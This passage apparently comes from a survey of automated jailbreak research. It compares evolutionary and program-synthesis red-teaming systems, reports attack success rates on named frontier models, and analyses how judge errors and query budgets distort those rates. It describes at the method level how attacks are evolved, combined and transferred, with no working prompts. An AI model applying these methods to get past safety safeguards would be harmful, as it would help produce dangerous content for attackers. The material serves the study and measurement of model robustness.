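On 400 HarmBench requests, RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% across 12 models, slightly ahead of AutoDAN-Turbo at 77.2%. It reached 79% or more on each of the ten small open models, but only 29.0% on GPT-4o mini and 6.0% on GPT-4.1 nano, where AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5%.

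### Diversity without a fixed grid

A grid can only separate attacks by features that someone chose in advance. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies instead of prompt texts, but its grid cells still have predefined labels. Another option is speciation, which groups similar prompts into species during the search and uses these groups to choose parents.

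In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested four ways of forming species. They measured similarity either with embeddings, as Open Sesame does, or with a model that estimates whether each prompt implies the other. They grouped prompts either around the fittest member of each species or by linking neighbours into chains. Each version ran ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 evaluations per run. Fitness was the illicit-content score that OpenAI's moderation system gave the answer, reduced by 15% if the answer was a refusal.

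| Similarity | Grouping | Median fitness of the top 50 prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Around the fittest member | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings | Chains of neighbours | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication | Around the fittest member | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication | Chains of neighbours | 0.80 | 2 |
| No species | None | 0.60 | None |

The chain method looks better, but ten runs are too few to be sure. Its estimated advantage in mean fitness was 0.05 with embeddings (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with implication (95% interval from just below zero to 0.32).

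The top 50 prompts became less varied during the search in every version, and neither grouping method consistently slowed the decline. The number of species was a poor predictor of both fitness and variety. One of the two versions with the highest fitness usually put nearly all its grouped prompts in a single species. This can happen through chaining, where A resembles B and B resembles C, so all three are grouped together even if A and C are not similar.

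The embedding and chain version came closest to the variety a grid is meant to provide. Its 21 highest-scoring species covered 20 different topics. In the implication and chain version, nearly half of the 70 highest-scoring prompts outside any species descended from one starting prompt. Shelar and Desell did not test a fixed grid, so their results don't show whether speciation is better or worse than Rainbow Teaming's approach. As with Kov, a high moderation score doesn't show that an answer addresses the request.

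### From prompts to programs

Training a model to refuse a stored prompt doesn't stop the program that wrote the prompt from writing others. EvoJail's candidates were already procedures for transforming requests, and several newer systems evolve complete programs that can query models, keep records and select what to try next. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using a language model to redesign whole red-teaming systems.

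EvoSynth, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts*, divides the work among several language-model agents. One proposes an idea for an attack, and another writes a program that carries it out. After a failure, the second agent revises the code using the target's answer and the judge's verdict. Programs that score well enough join a collection, and a third agent chooses among them using a running estimate Q of each one's reward:

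$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \eta R$$

R is the latest reward, and η, set to 0.1, controls how quickly the estimate changes. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, an estimate of 0.50 for a program rises to 0.55 after a success and falls to 0.45 after a failure. This is a bandit method like those in GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM, but it chooses between programs instead of templates.

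Chen and colleagues tested EvoSynth on seven models using HarmBench requests, with at most 180 queries per request. EvoSynth attacks over multiple turns, as does X-Teaming, the strongest system they compared it with. The table gives the share of requests for which a majority of three language models judged the answer fully harmful.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 Chat | Average of seven models |
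|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 85.5% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| X-Teaming | 52.5% | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| PAIR | 10.0% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| TAP | 6.5% | 37.5% | 58.2% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 4.0% | 10.5% | 35.4% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 22.5% | 20.8% |

Rainbow Teaming's rates were low partly because the test required it to pursue specific requests. The single-turn methods were also at a disadvantage against systems that could continue a conversation. But that ability does not explain all of EvoSynth's lead, because its average rate fell from 95.9% to 68.1% when Chen and colleagues replaced the agent that writes programs with a simpler alternative.

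### RedDarwin: starting from published attacks

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 47 attacks that other researchers published between 2023 and 2026, whereas EvoSynth invents its programs. It converts each attack into a program with a standard interface, which takes a request, a target and some settings, and returns a record of the exchange and the final answer. A coding agent then creates new programs by revising one, combining two, or writing a new one after studying the collection and the record of past attempts.

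A program's fitness, R, is its average success rate on 50 AdvBench requests against four development targets: Qwen3.7 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. A new program is supposed to join the collection only if it beats the programs it was derived from or, if it wasn't derived from any, comparable programs already in the collection.

To choose parents for combination, RedDarwin looks at how well their offspring have done. For each program i with a set of offspring C, it draws a value from

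$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}\left(1 + \sum_{c \in C} R(c),\; 1 + \sum_{c \in C} (1 - R(c))\right)$$

and favours programs with high draws. A program whose two offspring scored 0.9 and 0.7 has the distribution Beta(2.6, 1.4), with a mean of 0.65. A program with no offspring has Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.50 but a wider spread, so it will sometimes draw the higher value and get a turn. GPTFuzzer also judges templates by the success of their rewrites, for much the same reason: a mediocre attack can contain a part that works well elsewhere. In RedDarwin, one combined program scored 24 points below its better parent, which should have excluded it from the collection, yet it became a parent of the only program to score 100%.

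The agent developed 72 candidates, and 65 entered the collection. Revision improved 44 of the 47 original attacks and raised the average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The 15 combinations beat the stronger of their parents by 10.7 points on average, and the ten entirely new programs had an average success rate of 83.2%.

Several of the originals are search methods from 2023 to 2025, so the results also show how these perform on models of 2026:

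| Method | Original | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 32.5% | 91.5% |
| PAIR | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 13.5% | 2.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 2.0% | 35.5% |
| TurboFuzzLLM | 0.0% | 26.0% |

The rates behind TAP's original average range from 96% on DeepSeek V4 Flash to 14% or less on the other three targets. Ma and colleagues ran their own conversions of these methods with fixed settings, so some of the low rates may come from the conversion or the settings rather than from the methods.

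### New requests and new models

Because the same requests, targets and judge had guided the evolution, Ma and colleagues froze the collection and ran a further test on 50 StrongREJECT requests, using the four development targets and three new ones. They chose programs by their development scores: the five best originals, and eleven evolved programs made up of the five best revisions, the three best combinations and the three best wholly new programs. These are the averages of their results:

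| Programs | Development requests and targets | New requests, same targets | New requests, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best originals | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Eleven evolved programs | 91.8% | 85.0% | 64.6% |

The evolved programs lost only about 7 points on new requests but another 20 on new targets, while the originals lost almost nothing on new targets. Evolution had partly fitted the programs to the models used in development, though they still did much better than the originals. Individual programs varied much more. One fell from 96.5% in development to 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and another rose from 78% to 84%. Keeping a collection is useful in practice because the best program for one model can be a poor choice for the next.

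In the final test, a coding agent could choose programs from the collection, adapt them and write more code. It could query the target at most ten times for each of the 50 requests. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, it succeeded on every request and never needed more than four queries. It succeeded on 92% of requests against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The evolutionary search had not used these three models, but it had used GPT-5.6 Luna, which may share weaknesses with Sol.

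RedDarwin's collection includes multi-turn attacks, which the agent could use, so not all of this is evidence about single-turn search. The rates are also far higher than in the 2026 study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, where tree search succeeded in less than 9% of attempts. However, that study tested different models and counted attempts instead of requests.

The limit of ten queries doesn't include the work of building the collection. Testing each of 72 candidates once on 50 requests and four targets takes 14,400 attacks, many of which use several queries. An attacker can reuse the collection for many later requests, but only while the programs keep working.

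A smaller experiment on Gemini 3.8 Flash tested how much of the success came from the collection and how much from the coding agent. With ten queries for each of 20 requests, the agent succeeded on 25% without any programs, 50% with the 47 originals and 75% with the full collection. A different agent improved only from 30% to 50% with the full collection. With only 20 requests, each one changes a success rate by 5 percentage points, but the results suggest that the published attacks helped about as much as the attacks evolved from them, and that the agent's skill in choosing among them also matters.

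## A 2026 test of templates, persuasion and tree search on Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) tested four kinds of attack on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Tree search was the most effective and static attacks were the least effective. The tests of MPA and TAP used 50 requests at a time, which is too few to measure a success rate below 2%, and several of the rates on the Claude models are that low.

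The first version, from June 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Franco later added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, and had a new panel of judges reassess every apparent success. The reassessment changed most of the original rates.

### The four attacks

The requests fall into ten categories of harm and 55 subcategories, with 28 to 599 requests each. The attacker sees only the text of the target's answers, which rules out AutoDAN's fitness score and MPA's prior because both need token probabilities. For attacks that need an attacker model, an open-weight Qwen model altered not to refuse writes the prompts.

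- h4rm3l is a collection of static attacks. Franco used six fixed ways of encoding, splitting or framing a request, and tried all six on every request.
- PAP, short for Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, rewrites the request once using a strategy that people use to persuade each other. It gets one try and no feedback.
- PAIR, the refinement loop, ran in eight parallel streams of up to 12 rounds, or at most 96 queries per request.
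- TAP, the tree search with pruning, ran for three rounds. It wrote three variations of each surviving prompt and kept the best four. If it starts from a single root, it sends at most 3, 9 and 12 prompts in the three rounds, or 24 in total.

This tree is small compared with the original TAP's ten rounds and ten surviving prompts, and it allows only a quarter of PAIR's maximum number of queries.

An automatic scorer guided the searches and flagged apparent successes. The flagged answers then went to a panel of five models from different companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of them judged it harmful.

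### Success rates

The table gives the ASR per attempt, with the number of successes in brackets. For PAIR, TAP and PAP, everything the attack did with one request counts as one attempt, so the ASR per attempt is also the ASR per request.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% (667) | 5.02% (393) | 8.75% (685) |
| PAIR | 7.66% (333) | 4.70% (177) | not run |
| PAP | 3.00% (235) | 0.42% (33) | 7.63% (597) |
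| h4rm3l | 0.17% (80) | 0.04% (17) | not run |

The h4rm3l rates look lower partly because each request counts six times. Even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 were on different requests, at least one of the six static attacks would have worked on only 1.0% of requests, an eighth of TAP's rate. These six attacks were already public, so developers have had time to train against them. The result doesn't show how well a new template from a search like GPTFuzzer's would work.

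TAP and PAP together succeeded most often on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5. Most of the difference between the two Fable models comes from persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite succeeded almost as often as a tree search.

These averages cover subjects with very different success rates. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8, but on only 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. On child safety, the rates were 18.6%, 10.2% and 5.5% respectively. When Franco pooled TAP and PAP for each of the 55 subcategories, the rates ranged from zero to 45.6%, with the highest on Fable 5.1.

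The study gives no success rate for the same requests without an attack. Some of the requests are for medical, legal or financial advice, which a model might sometimes give anyway. The table therefore shows how often each attack ended in a harmful answer, but not how much the attack raised that rate.

### TAP against PAIR

TAP's lead over PAIR in the table is unreliable because the two attacks were not tested on the same requests. PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and only 27 on Fable 5, where a software fault stopped the run. Franco calls the resulting 4.70% a lower bound. The count of 177 successes is a lower bound, but the rate could have risen or fallen if the run had covered the remaining requests.

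On Fable 5, PAIR appears to have covered three categories in full, which allows a direct comparison:

| Category, Fable 5 | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 8.2% (81) | 9.2% (91) |
| Privacy and data | 1.2% (6) | 2.4% (12) |
| Physical safety | 3.4% (30) | 6.0% (53) |

PAIR did better in all three, with 156 successes against TAP's 117. On Opus 4.8 it clearly led in cybersecurity, 18.5% to 11.4%, but trailed TAP in most other categories. Because PAIR could also use four times as many queries, the study can't show whether arranging the prompts in a tree helps. It gives no strong reason to think TAP is the better attack at these settings.

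### Prompts that drew no answer

The models differed greatly in how often they returned any text at all. Across TAP and PAP, Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. An empty response can never count as harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the attempts that drew a response:

$$\text{ASR among answered attempts} = \frac{\text{ASR}}{\text{share of attempts answered}}$$

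TAP had an ASR of 5.02% on Fable 5 and a corrected rate of 9.74%, which implies that about 52% of its attempts drew a response.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAP, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The correction brings TAP's rates much closer together. With this many attempts, chance could easily explain the remaining difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fable 5.1's rate is too much higher for chance to be a likely explanation, but Fable 5.1 faced a different attacker model. PAP's rates stay far apart, with Fable 5.1's still almost 14 times Fable 5's. Franco concludes that the three models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion, and much less in how well they resist search.

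That conclusion needs some care because each corrected rate covers a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 tends to return nothing for especially dangerous prompts, its corrected rate can't be fairly compared with Opus 4.8's.

Franco treats the empty responses as the model declining to reply, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that extra safeguards on the Fable models block some cybersecurity and biology requests. Blocked requests could account for some of the empty responses, and for the very low cybersecurity rates on both Fable models. If so, part of the difference that the correction removes comes from a working defence. An attacker gets nothing from an empty response whatever its cause, so the uncorrected rates better measure how often an attack succeeds.

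### Most successes came early

TAP found more than half of its successes on the Fable models in the first of its three rounds. Franco counted 364 first-round successes out of 670 on Fable 5.1, and 247 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is 52% of the total in the first version of the study and would be 63% of the revised total. PAIR's successes on Opus 4.8 were more spread out, but most came in the first two rounds. Chao and colleagues had found the same with PAIR in 2023.

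In its first round, TAP normally has no responses from the target to learn from. More than half of these successes therefore did not depend on feedback, although Franco classes TAP as an adaptive attack and emphasises the gap between adaptive and static attacks. Much of that gap seems to come from having a capable model rewrite each request individually, which PAP also does.

The later rounds still raised the share of requests answered on Fable 5.1 from 4.7% to 8.6%, using up to 21 more queries per request. Some of this gain may come from the extra tries alone. The study does not include a test with 24 independent first drafts per request, which would separate the effect of feedback from that of more attempts.

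Franco infers that deeper search brings diminishing returns. That is plausible, but the yield would fall from round to round in any search that stops at the first success on each request, because the easy requests drop out and leave the hard ones. The search also stopped after three rounds, so there is no evidence about later rounds.

As with MPA's short runs, 24 queries would be too few for MCTS's averages to guide a search very far. The early successes suggest that a short search with a good rewriting model can succeed on most of the requests that a three-round tree can. They don't show whether a search with hundreds of queries could succeed on the remaining requests.

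### What the panel rejected

The panel threw out a large part of what the scorer had flagged. Franco gives the share of flagged answers that survived, from which one can work out how often the scorer had reported a success:

| Attack and target | Attempts flagged by the scorer | Flagged answers confirmed by the panel | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Opus 4.8 | 49% | 15.5% | 7.66% |
| PAIR, Fable 5 | 16% | 29.6% | 4.70% |
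| TAP, Opus 4.8 | 16% | 54.4% | 8.52% |
| TAP, Fable 5 | 8% | 59.9% | 5.02% |
| TAP, Fable 5.1 | 9% | 93.8% | 8.75% |
| PAP, Opus 4.8 | 5% | 55.2% | 3.00% |
| PAP, Fable 5 | 1% | 54.1% | 0.42% |
| PAP, Fable 5.1 | 11% | 71.8% | 7.63% |

If the scorer had been the only judge, PAIR's success rate on Opus 4.8 would have been 49%, three times TAP's. Under the panel's judgments, it was less than 8%, slightly below TAP's. PAIR's rate probably fell the most because PAIR could try up to 96 prompts per request and stopped when the scorer counted an answer as a success. The more prompts a search tries, the more likely it is to find an answer that the scorer overrates.

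These false alarms may also have lowered PAIR's final success rate. On Opus 4.8, the scorer wrongly reported success on about 1,800 requests. If each report ended the search, PAIR stopped on those requests with part of its budget unused, and some of them might have succeeded later.

The panel saw only flagged answers, so it could remove false successes but not recover real ones the scorer had missed. This matters most for TAP on Fable 5.1, where the attacker model also served as the scorer. The panel confirmed nearly everything that scorer flagged, which could mean that the scorer was accurate or that it was strict and missed some real successes.

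### How strict the five judges were

Gemini 3.8 Flash judged only 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four judges found 58.3% to 66.5% harmful. Those four agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of answers. Because Gemini so often judged answers not harmful, most successes required all four other judges to find the answer harmful.

Franco also calculated the combined rate for TAP and PAP with every possible threshold:

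| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row. The order of the other two depends on the threshold, and Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough. Requiring all five votes instead of four halves the rate on Fable 5.1 but cuts the rate on Opus 4.8 by three quarters, so Gemini accepted a much smaller share of the successes on Opus 4.8.

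No one has checked a large sample of the answers by hand, but Franco read a small random sample of the PAP successes on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational note but then gave the harmful content. A keyword judge that looks for refusal phrases would have scored many of these as failed attacks.

### From the first version to the revision

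The first version used three judges, Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, and counted an answer as a success if two of them agreed. One judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged answers, so in practice a flagged answer needed only one more vote. Franco replaced the panel for this reason.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, first version | Opus 4.8, revised | Fable 5, first version | Fable 5, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
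| TAP | 11.51% | 8.52% | 6.10% | 5.02% |
| PAIR | 7.98% | 7.66% | 4.30% | 4.70% |
| PAP | 3.67% | 3.00% | 0.54% | 0.42% |
| h4rm3l | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The number of attempts is the same in both versions, so the changes seem to come only from the judges. On Opus 4.8, TAP lost about a quarter of its successes, and its lead over PAIR shrank from 3.5 points to 0.9. PAIR's rate on Fable 5 rose, so the new panel was not stricter in every case. In the first version, TAP had 150 successes and PAIR had 146 in the three categories that PAIR covered in full on Fable 5.

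*Jailbreaks and Frontier Models*, AI4I's June 2026 announcement, still gives the older figures for TAP's rates, 11.5% and 6.1%.

### Did Fable 5.1 really get worse?

Franco changed the attacker model and TAP's scorer, as well as the target, between the tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. He used Qwen3-32B to write the prompts for the first two models and the newer Qwen3.8-27B for Fable 5.1. A better attacker model could raise the success rate even if the target were no weaker. The scorer changed from Qwen3.7 Max to the attacker model itself, and this affects which branches the search explores.

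Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains the whole difference. A better attacker should help all attacks about equally, but PAP's rate rose 18-fold while TAP's rose by three quarters. It also should not lower the rate on any subject, yet TAP's rate on child safety fell by nearly half. The two attackers are also similar in size and come from the same family.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the quality of the writing may matter more to PAP, which depends entirely on one draft, than to TAP, which can make up for a poor draft with others. Running PAP on Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so and considers the direction of the change well supported but not its size.

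Anthropic's own tests found a change in the same direction. On single-turn harmful requests with no attack and no system prompt, the share of harmless responses fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, so the share of undesirable responses rose by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic also describes the pattern Franco noticed, in which the model refuses the explicit request and then gives related practical detail. Its grading was deliberately strict, and many of these responses discouraged the harmful activity.

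With Anthropic's claude.ai system prompt, the two models were almost equal, at 99.54% and 99.53%. Franco attacked the models through an API and did not reproduce a full production set-up with system prompts, output filters and monitoring, so the success rates would probably be lower against a complete product.

Fable 5.1 was also harder to break in a test with a different automated attacker. The security company Gray Swan tried to get information from it on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones, or 1% overall. This rate can't be compared directly with Franco's 8.75% because the questions, safeguards and standard of success all differ.

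### Other models and newer ones

None of the four attacks uses MCTS or a genetic algorithm, so the study provides no direct evidence about how GPTFuzzer, MPA or AutoDAN would do against these models.

In 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI looked instead for universal jailbreaks. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists the areas as chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Using two search strategies, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

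This is compatible with TAP's success on 8.52% of requests against Opus 4.8. TAP writes a new prompt for each request, and that prompt has to work only once, while a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in an area. A model can therefore resist every reusable attack that a tester finds and still comply with individually written prompts. The results for Grok and Gemini also show that static attacks, which almost always fail on Claude models, may not fail as consistently on other companies' models.

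*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) includes the comparison with plain requests that Franco's study lacks. Across all the systems tested, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% were unsafe with one. More than half of the unsafe responses under attack might therefore have occurred anyway. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, as GPT-3.5 had done with known templates in late 2023.

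These results are already at least one model release out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). PAP's rate differed so much between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that neither rate is a safe estimate for Fable 5.2.

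## Why reported success rates differ so widely

In 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that RedDarwin succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.6 Sol and 92% against Claude Sonnet 5. In the same year, Franco reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that tree search (TAP) succeeded on 5.02% of requests against Claude Fable 5. All three models were among the leading ones that year.

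### RedDarwin and Franco's study compared

| | RedDarwin, final test | Franco's study, TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 from StrongREJECT | 7,826 in ten categories |
| Targets | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 |
| Attacker | A coding agent with 112 attack programs, some of them multi-turn | A Qwen model that rewrites single messages |
| Queries per request | Up to 10 | Up to 24 |
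| Judge | One model, and only its top score counts | Five models, of which four must agree |
| Success rate | 80% to 100% | 5.0% to 8.8% |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between the 92% and 5.02% success rates. The 92% rate comes from only 50 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%, while the 5.02% rate comes from 7,826 requests and is accurate to within about half a percentage point.

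The number of queries doesn't explain the difference in success rates either, since RedDarwin's agent was allowed fewer than TAP. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent succeeded on 9 of 20 requests after one query each. However, the query limit doesn't count the agent's own computation between calls to the target. The agent also kept its records from one request to the next, while TAP starts each request afresh.

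The choice of requests probably matters more, but not enough to explain the difference in reported rates. TAP's highest rate in any of Franco's ten categories was 18.6%, so no mix of those categories could have produced an overall rate above that. The StrongREJECT requests may be easier than those in all ten categories, but neither study tested the other's requests.

Franco's standard for success was stricter, but TAP's rate on Opus 4.8 would have been only 16% even without the panel of judges. RedDarwin's judge was slightly lenient. It accepted 47 of 100 answers that two people also checked. The published agreement rates imply that one person rejected five of those 47 and the other rejected three. If the same share of the successes on Sonnet 5 were false, the 92% success rate would fall to between 82% and 86%.

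That leaves the targets and the attacks. All four of Franco's attacks are also among the 47 published attacks that RedDarwin started from, and Ma and colleagues tested them before revising them. This allows a rough comparison:

| Original attack | Qwen3.7 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude models (Franco) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8% | 12% | 96% | 14% | 5.0% to 8.8% |
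| PAIR | 16% | 4% | 48% | 6% | 4.7% to 7.7% |
| PAP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.4% to 7.6% |
| h4rm3l | 6% | 0% | 88% | 0% | 0.04% to 0.17% |

The two studies used different settings, and Franco counted each h4rm3l transformation separately, but their results for the old attacks largely agree, except on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The results differ once RedDarwin improves the attacks. Its revised version of TAP raised the success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna from 14% to 92% with the same requests and judge, and reached 78% on new requests.

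Better attacks are therefore the most likely reason for most of the gap. The target could also matter a lot, as the DeepSeek column shows. The two studies have no target in common, so we can't tell from them how much harder Fable 5 is to break than Sonnet 5.

### What the percentage counts

Even a single set of answers can produce very different success rates. Yu and colleagues tried 77 human-written templates on 100 questions, which gave 7,700 answers per target:

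| What counts as a success | Llama-2-7B | ChatGPT (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt counts separately | 1.2% | 29% |
| The best single template works on the question | 20% | 99% |
| At least one of the best five works | 47% | 100% |
| At least one of the 77 works | 54% | 100% |

The first row describes an attacker who picks a template at random, and the last describes one who tries all 77 on every question. The two middle rows describe an attacker who already knows which templates work best. Yu and colleagues identified those templates using the same 100 questions, so an attacker with new questions would probably do slightly worse.

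Two methods' success rates are not comparable if they are measured differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Huang and colleagues, who compared the gradient method GCG with a method that only varies how the target samples its answers. They reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 31% for GCG and 89% for the new method. But GCG got one answer per request, while the new method generated 392 and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest.

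### Many tries at the same request

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |

An attack can therefore reach a high success rate without any clever search. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times, at a setting that made its answers highly random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, with about 50 tries each.

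The judges differed, and many of the requests were mild. Llama 2 answered 31% of the requests on the first try with no attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. The result is still useful as a minimum standard, because a search should beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

An average success rate for one try doesn't determine the rate for many tries, because the chance of success varies between requests. If every request has a 10% chance of success on each try, ten independent tries succeed on about 65% of requests. If the target model always answers a tenth of the requests and never answers the others, the average for one try is also 10%, but ten tries still succeed on only 10%.

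TAP's results on Fable 5.1 are closer to the second case. Its first round, with up to three prompts, succeeded on 4.7% of requests. If all requests had been equally hard and later prompts had been as effective as the first ones, 24 prompts would have succeeded on about 32%. The actual figure was 8.6%, so most of the remaining requests must have been much harder.

Ma and colleagues show how the success rate depends on the query budget by calculating it at every number of queries up to the limit. The rate at b queries, written ASR@b, is the share of requests with at least one success among their first b queries. In the small Gemini test, the rate rose from 45% after one query to 60% after five and 75% after ten. Readers can compare results from a study that allowed five queries with the 60% figure.

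### Why search magnifies judge errors

A search usually stops at the first answer its judge accepts. If the judge misses a real success, the search continues and may find another, but if it accepts a harmless answer, the search ends and records a false success. The chance of recording a false success therefore grows with the number of tries allowed.

Yu and colleagues compared five judges on 1,540 ChatGPT answers that they had labelled by hand:

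| Judge | Harmful answers it accepted as successes | Harmless answers it accepted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 34.31% | 8.84% |
| OpenAI's moderation system | 12.66% | 3.31% |
| ChatGPT | 87.78% | 12.26% |
| GPT-4 | 92.47% | 8.24% |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 94.12% | 2.71% |

The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers to the same 77 templates, though with different questions. Its error rate could be quite different on another target or on templates that a search has rewritten.

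The more queries an attack makes per question, the more likely the judge is to record a false success. GPTFuzzer needed about 23 queries per question when it started with the best five templates. If all 23 answers were harmless and the judge's errors were independent, a false positive rate of 2.71% would give a 47% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.9729^23). With 100 queries, the chance would be 94%. GPT-4's false positive rate of 8.24% would give an 86% chance after 23 queries.

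GPTFuzzer's results show that the errors are not independent. When the search started with templates that had never worked on Llama-2, it failed on 25 of 46 questions. In each failed search, the classifier rejected 500 answers in a row. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 2.71%, the chance of 500 straight rejections would be about one in a million per search.

A likely reason is that a model tends to refuse similar prompts in similar words, so a judge tends to classify those refusals the same way, whether correctly or not. False successes then cluster on certain requests. For example, if the judge made all its errors on a tenth of the requests, false successes could not occur on more than that tenth, however many tries were made.

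Searching can also raise the judge's error rate, because the program builds on prompts whose answers the judge scored highly, including those it scored too highly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 6,642 hand-labelled answers from four open models, all of which an automated judge had already scored as harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges would do better on ordinary answers, since this sample leaves out everything the first judge rejected, including the obvious refusals. But a search stops on answers like those in the sample, which a judge has scored as harmful. False positives especially inflated the results of Best-of-N, which randomly alters a request and can try up to 10,000 versions.

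Even without a search, the same judge distorts low rates more than high ones. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha),$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of harmful and harmless answers that the judge accepts. With the error rates of GPTFuzzer's classifier, a true rate of 50% would appear as 48%, but a true rate of 1% would appear as 3.6%. Most of the reported successes against a very resistant model could then be false. Equal accuracy on two targets is not enough to make the comparison fair. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, a judge is right 80% of the time on both targets and both have a true rate of 50%, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

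Judges can also miss successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A specialised classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general language models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, so one of these judges would report roughly ten times as many successes as another on the same answers.

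One way to correct for answers the judge wrongly accepted is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its accepted answers that people also consider harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted answers per request. RedDarwin's agent found an average of 2.6 different programs that worked on each request, so many of its successes probably don't rest on a single mistaken verdict.

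### Rebuilding published attacks

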